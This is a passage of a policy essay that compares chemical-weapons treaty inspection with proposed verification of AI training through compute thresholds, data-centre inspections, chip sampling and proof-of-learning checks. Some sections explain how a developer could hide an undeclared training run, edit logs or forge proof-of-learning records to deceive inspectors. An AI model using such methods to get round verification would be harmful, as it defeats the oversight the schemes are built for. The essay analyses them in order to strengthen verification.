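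The general purpose criterion made any Novichok meant for an attack illegal all along, but no inspector went to Russia to look for one. Trapp notes that British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but never formally pursued it at the OPCW as a breach of the treaty. Britain also did not request a challenge inspection.

Listing the agents did help in smaller ways. Member states that work with them for defence must now declare the facilities where they do so, and the OPCW has added reference data on some of the agents to the database its inspectors and laboratories use. The next time someone uses a listed Novichok, chemists should be able to recognise it sooner.

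AI inspectors could face all three problems, and each needs a different remedy. If dangerous models fall below the compute threshold, governments can lower it. If a developer hides a large training run, someone has to find the data centre, because lowering the threshold won't help. If a small team gives an existing model a dangerous skill on a single server, inspectors have almost no chance of noticing, so the best protection is to control who can obtain the weights of capable models.

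The secrecy that kept Novichoks off the schedules could also recur with AI. A government laboratory might discover a cheap way to make a small model good at designing pathogens. Publishing the method would justify a lower threshold, but it would also show others how to use it. A treaty could let an expert panel examine such evidence in confidence and publish only the new threshold.

### How fast a compute threshold ages

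Sarin's entry in Schedule 1 is still current because sarin is as poisonous now as it was in 1997. A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured part of this effect in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using results from models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of skill at predicting text had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a skill level that takes 10^26 operations today would need far fewer after 20 months, roughly the time the Novichok amendment took:

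10^26 ÷ 2^(20/8) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 operations

Their uncertainty range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives values from 6 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25. The estimate is old by the field's standards and leaves out much of what developers do after pre-training. Predicting text is also only a rough proxy for dangerous ability.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues examined that later work, including techniques such as better prompting and giving a model access to tools. Most of the techniques improved results on the relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning, where it was involved, typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. California's threshold counts fine-tuning, but an extra 1% barely changes the total.

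Users can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it work longer on each problem. In a 2024 experiment on mathematics problems, Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra computing time could beat a model 14 times its size, if the small model already solved such problems some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pre-training worked better.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, is the hardest case for a threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 answers, most of them step-by-step reasoning, produced with the help of its much larger R1 model. The small model solved 73% of the problems in a demanding American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with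 reinforcement learning instead.

DeepSeek's fine-tuning needed very little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word or word fragment. Assume that the answers averaged 5,000 fragments and that the model went through them twice:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (800,000 × 5,000 × 2) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 operations

One server with eight B300 chips could do that in a little over two days. The total is less than 1/6,000 of the EU's threshold. By the same rule of thumb, pre-training the model underlying R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That was also below the threshold, although R1 rivalled one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

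A fixed threshold also becomes too broad. Developers' spending on compute has been growing quickly, so more of them exceed the threshold each year, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Legislators should raise the threshold as the frontier moves if they want to monitor only the few most advanced developers, but lower it if they want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

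Lowering the compute threshold works only temporarily. If the compute needed to reach a given skill level kept halving every eight months, a level that now takes 10^26 operations would take 10^24 in about four and a half years. A 100-day run of that size needs only about 116 B300s, which an ordinary company could own or rent, so inspectors would have far too many sites to check. A compute threshold can give governments a few years' warning of a particular danger but cannot contain it indefinitely.

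### Who should move the threshold

Governments could leave updates to experts, set a date for review, or let an official body change the threshold itself.

Experts are the most likely to notice that a threshold is out of date, but they depend on the information they receive and usually can only advise. The OPCW's advisory board faced both limits in 2011. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of the same board expects AI to help the organisation anticipate new chemicals of concern, including some that the schedules may not cover, but warns that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. The group concludes that no single assessment can remain sufficient and recommends continued monitoring, possibly through periodic reviews or expert meetings.

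A fixed review date forces governments to discuss the threshold, but they do not have to change it. The Convention's members held review conferences in 2003, 2008 and 2013 without changing the schedules. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the one that contains the compute threshold, but the legislature may ignore the advice.

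Delegated powers are faster. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a set period, normally three months. EU members are used to giving the Commission such powers, but the United States and China would be much less willing to let an international secretariat decide which of their companies had to accept inspectors.

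The Convention's objection period suggests a compromise. An expert panel could propose a new threshold every year, and it would take effect unless two thirds of the AI treaty's council voted against it. Under the present chemical rules, by contrast, the list changes only if a state proposes it. A single objection would not delay the new threshold, whereas objections by Russia and Burundi held up the Novichok amendment for more than seven months.

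Developers would need some notice before the threshold falls, because they plan large training runs months ahead. The treaty would also need a rule for models that already exist by then. The OPCW faced a similar problem in 2020, when it had to tell members what to do about facilities already working with the newly listed agents. An AI treaty would have to require developers to keep records of runs below the threshold before it is lowered. Otherwise, inspectors would have little to check when those models come under the treaty.

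## Declaring sites and inspecting them routinely

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention start from what governments declare each year, and inspectors visit only a small share of the declared sites.

### The yearly declaration

Every member must set up a national authority, an office that collects figures from companies and deals with the OPCW. Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and contacts about 350 organisations a year. The organisations enter their figures in a secure online database, and officials send the national return to the OPCW in The Hague.

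Figures for the past year are due within 90 days after it ends. Plans for the coming year are due 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 facilities and 60 days before for Schedule 2 and 3 sites. The Secretariat can therefore compare plans with later figures for many sites.

Many states file their declarations late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that met the March 2026 deadline, six of them with nothing to declare. The previous year, 76 states filed on time, and late filings had raised the total to 101 by the end of March 2026. Kuwait sent its 2024 figures on 30 March 2026, almost twelve months late. The other 92 members had sent nothing for that year. Most of them probably have little industry to report, but a missing declaration doesn't show that anyone has checked. In November 2025, 62 members had no law to carry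 out the Convention or only a partial one, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Without such a law, a government may be unable to make companies report.

Inspectors never check some declarations. Members must report which riot control agents they hold, such as the tear gas CS, but they do not have to accept routine inspections of these stocks. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told members that his staff therefore could not verify that the agents were used only for police work. By then, laboratories had found CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine collected along the front line, where the Convention forbids its use as a weapon.

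### From selection to final report

The Secretariat chooses which Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites to inspect largely by the risk they pose. For Schedule 3 sites and the catch-all class of other chemical production facilities, software selects sites at random, weighted by geographical spread and what the Secretariat knows about each plant. The OPCW then notifies the national authority, which alerts the company.

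The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* gives the limits that apply in the United States. The limits for the three lower classes match those in the treaty's Verification Annex, which contains the detailed rules for inspectors.

| Class of site | Notice before arrival | Maximum length | Yearly limit per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 72 hours for the first visit, 24 hours for later ones | Set in an agreement for each facility | Set by the OPCW for each facility |
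| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | Two |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two |
| Other chemical production facilities | 120 hours | 24 hours | Two |

When the inspectors arrive, the site's managers brief them for up to three hours on the plant, its activities and its safety rules. The inspectors then tour the plant. At a Schedule 2 site they may look at storage tanks, feed lines, the outside of reaction vessels, control equipment and waste treatment. They mainly check whether the declared quantities are right and whether the site is making anything on Schedule 1.

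Inspectors check a site's declaration against its records. If a company declares that it made 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol and sold it to ink makers, its raw material purchases, batch records and invoices should be consistent with roughly that amount. At Schedule 2 sites, the host must provide the relevant records. At Schedule 3 and catch-all sites, inspectors see them only if the host state agrees that they would help. Inspectors may also interview staff with a government representative present.

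A chemical sample is the strongest evidence, but inspectors rarely ask for one. Plant staff usually draw the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors then analyse it on site with a portable instrument that separates the mixture and identifies its components by the masses of their fragments. Six of the OPCW's industry inspections in 2025, or 3%, included sampling, and one of these was at a British catch-all site.

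Before leaving, the team goes over its preliminary findings with the hosts and gives them a written copy. The team then has ten days to write a factual report. The host state may add comments, and the Director-General receives the final version within 30 days of the inspection. The Director-General asks the state to explain anything that remains unclear, and takes the matter to the Executive Council if the explanation doesn't settle it.

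### The chance of a visit

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Inspectors went to 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 sites in the catch-all class. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the level before the COVID-19 pandemic.

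The 2026 plan is in doubt. Inspectors had completed 45 visits by 10 March, when Arias warned that insecurity and travel costs might prevent the rest. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told members the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. She said planned operations would have to stop from 1 December unless overdue contributions arrived soon, according to *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

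To see what such numbers mean for a company, take 5,000 as a round figure for the sites open to inspection worldwide, and suppose that the OPCW draws them evenly at random. With 200 inspections a year, a site has a 200/5,000 = 4% chance of a visit in any one year. Its chance of at least one visit in ten years is:

1 − (1 − 0.04)^10 ≈ 34%

| Inspections a year | Chance in one year | Chance of at least one visit in ten years |
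|---|---|---|
| 200 (carried out in 2025) | 4.0% | 34% |
| 210 (planned for 2026) | 4.2% | 35% |
| 241 (planned for 2027) | 4.8% | 39% |

In practice selection is uneven, and British figures give a more realistic estimate. From 2016 to 2025, Britain's catch-all sites received 40 inspections, while an average of 77 organisations a year filed declarations for such sites. That gives each organisation about a 5% chance of inspection a year, or 41% over a decade, even with few visits during the pandemic. The rate for Schedule 2 was about 10% a year. If an organisation has several sites, the chance for any one of them is lower.

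A site's chance of inspection also depends on its country. The Verification Annex limits the combined number of Schedule 3 and catch-all inspections that a state receives each year to three plus 5% of its declared sites in those classes, with a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such sites can receive four inspections, so each site has up to a 20% chance of a visit. A country with 1,000 sites can receive 20, so each site has a 2% chance at most. The rule spreads the burden among states, but inspectors therefore see the smallest share of sites in the countries with the most chemical industry.

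A manager can also exploit the annual limit of two visits per site. If a plant has had both by June, its manager knows that no routine inspector will return before January.

### What inspectors usually find

Inspectors mostly find paperwork errors, which the state then corrects in its declaration. A company may have reported the wrong tonnage or put a product in the wrong category, or a plant may no longer make enough to qualify. In Britain, all five inspections in 2025 ended without unresolved issues, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Two were at the Porton Down defence laboratory, which has a Schedule 1 facility and a store for old chemical weapons.

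By August 2025 inspectors had made 4,891 industry visits in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). None is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. That record is consistent with an honest industry, but it would look much the same if cheats avoided declared sites.

Routine inspections make cheating harder. A government that wants to make nerve agent would find it easiest to use an existing chemical plant, which already has trained staff, waste treatment and a plausible reason to order raw materials. If inspectors might arrive there with five days' notice, the government has to build a separate plant and hide its purchases.

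### Registering data centres and runs

An AI treaty could use the same cycle, with a national authority collecting two kinds of declaration. One would be a standing register of large data centres, listing each centre's owner, address, power supply, network layout and any major tenants, and the model and serial number of every AI chip. The other would be a notice of each planned training run above the threshold, stating the expected number of operations, the chips and dates, the kinds of data and the safety tests the developer intended to carry out. After the run, the developer would file the actual figures.

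The chemical regime's notice periods would be far too long. In 120 hours, a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each delivering 10^15 useful operations a second, could perform:

10^5 × 10^15 × 432,000 seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 operations

That is more than four times the EU's threshold. A dishonest developer could also spend the five days editing its logs.

Hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, offer an easy way to detect the editing. Each day the developer would send the inspectorate a hash of that day's logs and of any checkpoint it had saved, without sending the files themselves. When inspectors arrived weeks later, they would detect any change by recomputing the hashes from the files on site. But the method cannot show that a log was accurate when the developer wrote it.

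### A day in the data centre

The inspectors would first count the chips. They would compare the racks with the register, open a random selection of servers and read the serial numbers. The count would reveal chips that the owner had moved elsewhere or never declared.

Inspectors would next check the electricity meter. A declared run of 10^26 operations on 11,600 B300s for 100 days should use up to about 39 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. If the site used twice as much, the developer would have to account for the rest. However, electricity use gives only a rough estimate of computation. The calculation assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their peak rate. At 30%, much the same electricity could correspond to 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% to 1.25 × 10^26, so inspectors could not tell from the meter alone whether the run was above or below the threshold.

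If a company declares that a building only answers customers' queries, inspectors can also check whether very fast network cables connect the whole hall. Pre-training a large model requires such links among thousands of chips, while a few dozen linked chips can answer queries. This test is becoming weaker because companies like to build data centres that can do both jobs.

Then come the scheduler's logs. Inspectors would treat chip-hours rather as chemical inspectors treat tonnes, and check that the jobs add up to the site's capacity. A site with 100,000 B300s has 876 million chip-hours a year. Suppose that the owner cannot account for 1% of them:

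8.76 × 10^6 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 operations

A 1% gap in the accounts of chip use is large enough to hide a training run at three times the EU's compute threshold. Ordinary record-keeping may well leave a gap of that size, because chips break down, sit idle and run tests. Inspectors would therefore need some way to check what individual chips had been doing.

### How many chips to check

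They would not have to check all of them. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips at a site holds evidence of an undeclared run, and that inspectors examine n chips at random. The chance that one chip holds no evidence is 1 − f, and the chance that none of the n chips does is (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips hold evidence, 300 random checks find some with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

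| Share of chips with evidence | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to detect misuse of a given share of the chips hardly depends on the size of the site, as long as inspectors check only a small share of the chips. Three hundred checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. A developer would need about 1,160 B300s to hide a run of 10^25 operations over 100 days. At a site with 100,000, that is 1.16% of the chips, and 300 checks during the run would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of them.

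The formula assumes that a check never misses the evidence. If each check detects it only half the time, the 95% chance falls to 78%, and inspectors need about 600 checks to restore it. They must also choose the chips themselves, at the last moment, from the whole site. The formula does not cover chips in undeclared buildings.

Timing is a bigger problem. The developer in the example could use all 100,000 chips at once and finish the hidden run in about 28 hours. An inspector who arrived the next morning would find every chip back at its declared work, and would see no sign of the hidden run unless the chips had kept some record of it.

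### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposes a way to create such a record. It was one of the first detailed schemes for verifying training, and it has three parts.

Firmware, the chips' low-level software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chips' memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system.

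An inspector would pick chips at random, retrieve their snapshots and ask the developer which declared run each belonged to. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a violation. In the 28-hour example, all 100,000 chips might hold such a snapshot, so even a small sample could expose the run.

The plan depends on firmware that the owner cannot tamper with, despite having the chip for years. Chips on sale today do not keep such records for inspectors.

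### Checking that the checkpoints match

The second part of Shavit's plan builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that a developer save checkpoints and training data during a run so that a verifier could repeat parts of the run. Because chips round numbers slightly differently each time, the verifier has to accept results that nearly match the saved checkpoints.

That tolerance makes some cheating possible. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the original method, showed that an attacker could fool the check with a forged record.

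*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents defences against the attacks known at the time. One defence relies on a model's temporary tendency to do unusually well on examples it has just seen. If a developer claims that a model trained on certain documents just before a checkpoint, the verifier can test whether the checkpoint predicts those documents better than it would if it had not just trained on them. This takes much less computation than repeating the training. The experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier systems.

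Repeating even a small part of a frontier training run takes a lot of computation. Suppose that checkpoints divide a run of 10^26 operations into 1,000 equal stretches and that inspectors repeat ten of them. That takes 10^24 operations, or nearly twelve days on 1,000 B300s. If the developer has falsified a quarter of the stretches, the inspectors have about a 94% chance of catching at least one. If it has falsified only 1%, because it used forbidden data in a short part of the run, the chance is about 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspectors would have to repeat about a quarter of the run.

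Repeating randomly chosen stretches of training is therefore a good way to expose a largely invented record, but it will probably miss a brief deviation. Inspectors could improve their chances of catching one by repeating stretches where the model's error or weights changed unusually, and by running the data test, which takes less computation, on all the others.

### Which steps work today

Later work has paid more attention to what states could do before anyone builds Shavit's chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. If no one trusts the chips' records, inspectors can watch the people and machines instead, provided governments want an agreement enough to let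 them in.

Harack and colleagues (2025) are also fairly optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they conclude that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, in some cases with existing hardware or small changes to it. For other agreements, states would first have to develop verification equipment and install it at large data centres. The choice of rule therefore matters, because a limit on the number of chips at a site is much easier to check than a ban on a particular kind of training.

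Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of the prospects in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but stress that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. Their plan combines security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that inspectors would still have other evidence if one failed.

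For a routine inspection in 2026, the position is roughly as follows:

| Step | What it shows | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and counting them on site | The most the site could have trained | Yes |
| Reading power meters | Roughly how busy the site was | Yes |
| Tracing network links | Whether many chips could train one model together | Yes, but the result is often ambiguous |
| Comparing logs with earlier hashes | Whether anyone changed the logs after filing | Yes, but the original entries may be false |
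| Repeating stretches of a run | Whether the declared code and data produce the checkpoint | Yes in small tests; costly and unproven against cheats at the frontier |
| Reading past snapshots from chips | What the chips did between visits | No |

An inspectorate could start with the measures in the first four rows, which could catch careless or large violations. A careful developer that falsified its logs from the start could still hide a training run among its declared work. The measures in the last two rows would help most against such a developer, but their equipment must also protect company secrets, a problem familiar to chemical inspectors.

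### Few sites, ambiguous machines

An inspectorate that made 200 visits a year, as the OPCW did in 2025, could visit each of the 50 largest AI data centres four times a year if no other sites qualified for inspection. The treaty would have to define qualifying sites carefully, because many commercial data centres are bigger than the 16-megawatt site that could reach California's threshold in 100 days. Including them all would spread inspections too thinly, as happened under the chemical regime.

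Once inside a chemical plant, inspectors can infer a good deal about its purpose from its equipment. Making nerve agents requires corrosion-resistant vessels, tightly sealed pipes, filtered air and strong protection for the workers. Some pesticide makers need these things too, but an inspector who found them at a factory that declared only a mild detergent would want to know why. Inspectors cannot infer the purpose of a rack of AI chips from the hardware in this way.

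Inspectors of AI training also have less time. A run of 10^26 operations would take just under twelve days on 100,000 B300s, so an inspector who arrives on a random day of the year has about a 3% chance of finding it in progress. Four such visits a year raise the chance to only about 12%. Until chips can keep a trustworthy record, inspectors may have to stay at the largest sites year-round.

OPCW inspectors stayed at American destruction plants around the clock while the plants were destroying chemical weapons. To do the same at 20 AI sites, with two inspectors always on duty at each and about five people sharing each post, an agency would need roughly 200 inspectors.

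## Getting companies to accept inspection

Inspectors depend on the companies they visit, because those companies keep the records and can hire lawyers and lobbyists to block inspections. American chemical companies once helped defeat a treaty against poison gas, but in 1997 their main trade association lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes an executive who said senators acted surprised every time he asked for their vote.

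### From opposition to support

Some American chemical companies made poison gas during the First World War and afterwards lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, traces the industry's later change in attitude to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image.

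The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made these weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also wanted to help write a treaty rather than have one imposed on them, and they knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad. In 1987 the association's board formally committed it to work for the treaty.

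Supporting inspections was harder. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who led the association's work on the treaty, said that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential".

In September 1989, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra to break the deadlock in the Geneva negotiations, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. The industry's reputation had suffered because investigators had linked the spread of chemical weapons to private sales, including European firms' dealings with Libya. Representatives of 95% of the world's chemical production pledged to help achieve a ban. An Australian delegate said it was the first time the global industry had "ever made a statement on anything", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort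 on Arms*.

The pledge did not specify what inspectors would be allowed to see. Trade associations from North America, Western Europe, Japan and Australia then formed a group that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. Its experts helped write the procedures for plant inspections, including limits on intrusion and protection for trade secrets.

In June 1991 the chemical industry associations asked for inspections to cover more plants. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made listed chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections among all the plants in the world that could make weapons agents or their ingredients. Each plant would have only a small chance of a visit, foreign competitors would share the burden, and governments would find it harder to hide weapons work in an ordinary plant.

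The US government liked the companies' proposal to widen inspections until it realised that inspectors might gain routine access to sensitive military sites. Some developing countries feared that the proposal would harm their young chemical industries. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the negotiators widened inspections considerably, but less than the companies had suggested. The treaty's catch-all class came out of this debate.

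### Trial inspections at working plants

Governments and companies tested the procedures before the treaty was finished. They held more than 200 trial inspections at government and industrial sites. The United States ran seven, two of them simulations. Three took place at these chemical plants:

| Date | Plant | Product | Type of inspection tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | Akzo Chemicals, West Virginia | DMMP, an industrial chemical that can be turned into nerve agent | Routine |
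| March 1990 | Alcolac, Baltimore | Thiodiglycol, the raw material for mustard gas | Routine |
| September 1990 | Monsanto, Louisiana | A herbicide containing phosphorus | Challenge, with negotiated access |

In Baltimore, the participants rehearsed the full cycle of a routine inspection. The plant filed a declaration and received a first visit, the two sides agreed in writing on what later inspectors could see, and a team returned to inspect the plant under that agreement.

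The trials also produced evidence about costs. The company in the first American trial spent 100 staff hours and put the cost at $10,000. Industry representatives doubted that figure, because a real inspection by foreign nationals would probably follow different procedures. The Pentagon estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for large, complex sites with classified or highly proprietary work. OTA thought this range might be too high, partly because a company buys covers for its sensitive equipment only once and its staff get faster with practice.

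### The manufacturers' case in the Senate

On 15 April 1997, two weeks before the Convention took effect, the association's president, Frederick Webber, testified at a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He brought a letter of support signed by executives of 40 companies, including Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. Webber said that only about 200 American facilities would have to both file reports and accept inspections, and that most of them belonged to his members. He argued that the benefits far outweighed the costs, but gave no estimate of what an inspection would cost. Other companies and groups did:

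| Source | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees | Up to $50,000 per inspection |
| Sterling Chemicals | At least $200,000 to $300,000 to prepare for and complete one inspection |
| US Business and Industrial Council, which represents mid-sized firms | $10,000 to $500,000 per company |
| Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner | Up to $500,000 a year for reporting at three refineries |

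Some of these fears came from misreading the treaty. Senator Joseph Biden pointed out that oil refineries were exempt, and that another worried witness, who made plastic pipe fittings, would not face routine inspections. Sterling's position was unclear, because one of its top executives had signed Webber's letter.

Most American sites also had little chance of a visit. By Biden's figures, about 1,900 would declare Schedule 3 chemicals or belong to the catch-all class, and the treaty allowed at most 20 inspections a year among them. Each site's chance of inspection was about 1% a year. If a visit cost $50,000, the average cost per site would be about $500 a year, or $3,000 at the top of Sterling's range. A company that prepared well in advance would pay for its preparations even if it was never inspected.

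Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical worried more about trade secrets than money. He explained that large manufacturers mostly make bulk chemicals such as ethylene, using processes that anyone can license or find in published literature. These companies compete on the size and location of their plants. Dixie made small batches of speciality chemicals by methods it had developed itself. An inspector who saw the temperatures, pressures and catalysts would know how to make the product, and Dixie's advantage would be "gone forever". The large companies could therefore support inspections at less risk than some of their smaller competitors.

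### Why the large companies agreed

In 1996 Webber's association warned that American companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out of the treaty. At the hearing Webber corrected this to between $500 million and $600 million in exports and imports combined. Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and a leading opponent, noted that the association had more recently put lost sales at no more than $227 million. He also said that a single pesticide, sold largely to countries outside the treaty, accounted for more than half of the new figure, and Webber could not answer him on the spot.

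Even the original $600 million was only 1% of the industry's exports, which Webber put at more than $60 billion. The treaty banned trade with non-members in Schedule 1 chemicals from the start and in Schedule 2 chemicals from April 2000. Exporters of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members need a certificate of permitted use from the buyer's government. Few American sales fell under these rules, but Webber feared that they were "the tip of the iceberg". Germany had already announced further restrictions on trade with non-members from 29 April. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, also warned that staying out of the treaty could cost American chemical companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

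This threat was credible because more than 70 countries had already ratified the treaty, and it was about to take effect without the United States. If the Senate refused to ratify it, German and Japanese companies could trade freely with one another but not with American ones.

The association supported a ban in 1978, long before anyone had agreed on trade rules, so reputation and the wish to influence the treaty explain that early support better than trade does. The trade penalty made ratification urgent in 1997. The companies also hoped for looser export controls, which OTA called a strong incentive. They wanted routine inspections partly because these would make challenge inspections at their plants less likely.

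*Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) reports that governments elsewhere also often had to persuade their chemical industries before they could join the treaty. American companies had extra bargaining power because the treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

### The price of consent

The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, but attached conditions, one of which forbids transferring samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about a trial in which soil and water from outside rocket propellant buildings revealed classified ingredients.

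In October 1998 Congress passed the law that applies the treaty to American companies. If a company refuses a routine inspection, officials must obtain an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection of a private site, they need a criminal search warrant, so they must show a judge probable cause to suspect a violation. The law also allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

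The rule on warrants probably does little to hinder routine inspections, since officials expected most companies to let inspectors in voluntarily. Challenge inspections are harder to reconcile with American law. Bailey pointed out that the accusing state does not have to supply evidence, so a judge might have no grounds to issue a warrant. She predicted that other governments would follow the American example and turn inspectors away. Biden answered that the treaty was never meant to allow frivolous challenges, so it was reasonable to ask for a good reason.

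The president's power to refuse an inspection is more damaging, because the treaty does not allow a host country to turn away a challenge inspection. The rule that only American laboratories may analyze samples also weakens inspections, since a rival government has little reason to trust their results. The law and its regulations took so long that the OPCW did not begin inspecting American industry until 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. American companies had asked for the same burdens as their foreign competitors, but the OPCW inspected only the competitors during those years.

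### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, note that no other treaty has reached as far into private business as the chemical convention. In the 1990s, governments tried to add a protocol to the biological convention that would do something similar.

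By spring 2001 the chairman of the talks had produced a full draft. Under it, states would declare certain sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants, and inspectors would visit a small number of them at random. Inspectors could also investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator said the protocol would not help verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed.

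The main association of American drug companies had supported the chemical treaty but opposed the random visits in the biological protocol. Its members would accept investigations only when there was evidence of a violation. Drug companies had more to lose from a visit than most chemical manufacturers, because someone who stole a few cells of a company's production strain could grow as many as they liked, without the factory needed to make more of a chemical like thiodiglycol.

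Drug companies also feared false accusations. Bailey told the senators that after a reciprocal visit to an American drug plant, Russian inspectors announced outside, in Russian, that the plant was involved in making biological weapons. American news organisations did not pick up the story, but the incident showed how a visit could harm an innocent company.

Other factors besides the drug industry's opposition helped defeat the protocol. American officials doubted that inspections could work, because a tank that grows a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and staff can sterilise the tank before inspectors arrive. The Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence projects to protect. Some developing countries wanted Western governments to end their export controls on biotechnology, which the United States would not do. The new Bush administration also distrusted arms control treaties in general.

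Industry opposition to the biological weapons protocol probably mattered mainly because it left the protocol's American supporters without a business ally. In 1997, by contrast, senators who favoured the chemical treaty could cite support from the companies that inspectors would visit. Drug companies also faced no pressure from trade. The American refusal ended the biological talks, so American companies could not be left outside a treaty that other countries had joined.

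### AI companies in 2026

AI companies have begun to accept some outside scrutiny, all of it voluntary. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies and agreed on a framework for government reviews of frontier models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the text was not made public and that smaller developers were unhappy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish it.

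The White House accord followed on 29 September. On 3 December the administration said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The companies must therefore choose auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors hired by a company are also less independent than OPCW inspectors, whom the company neither chooses nor pays.

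Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. They would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

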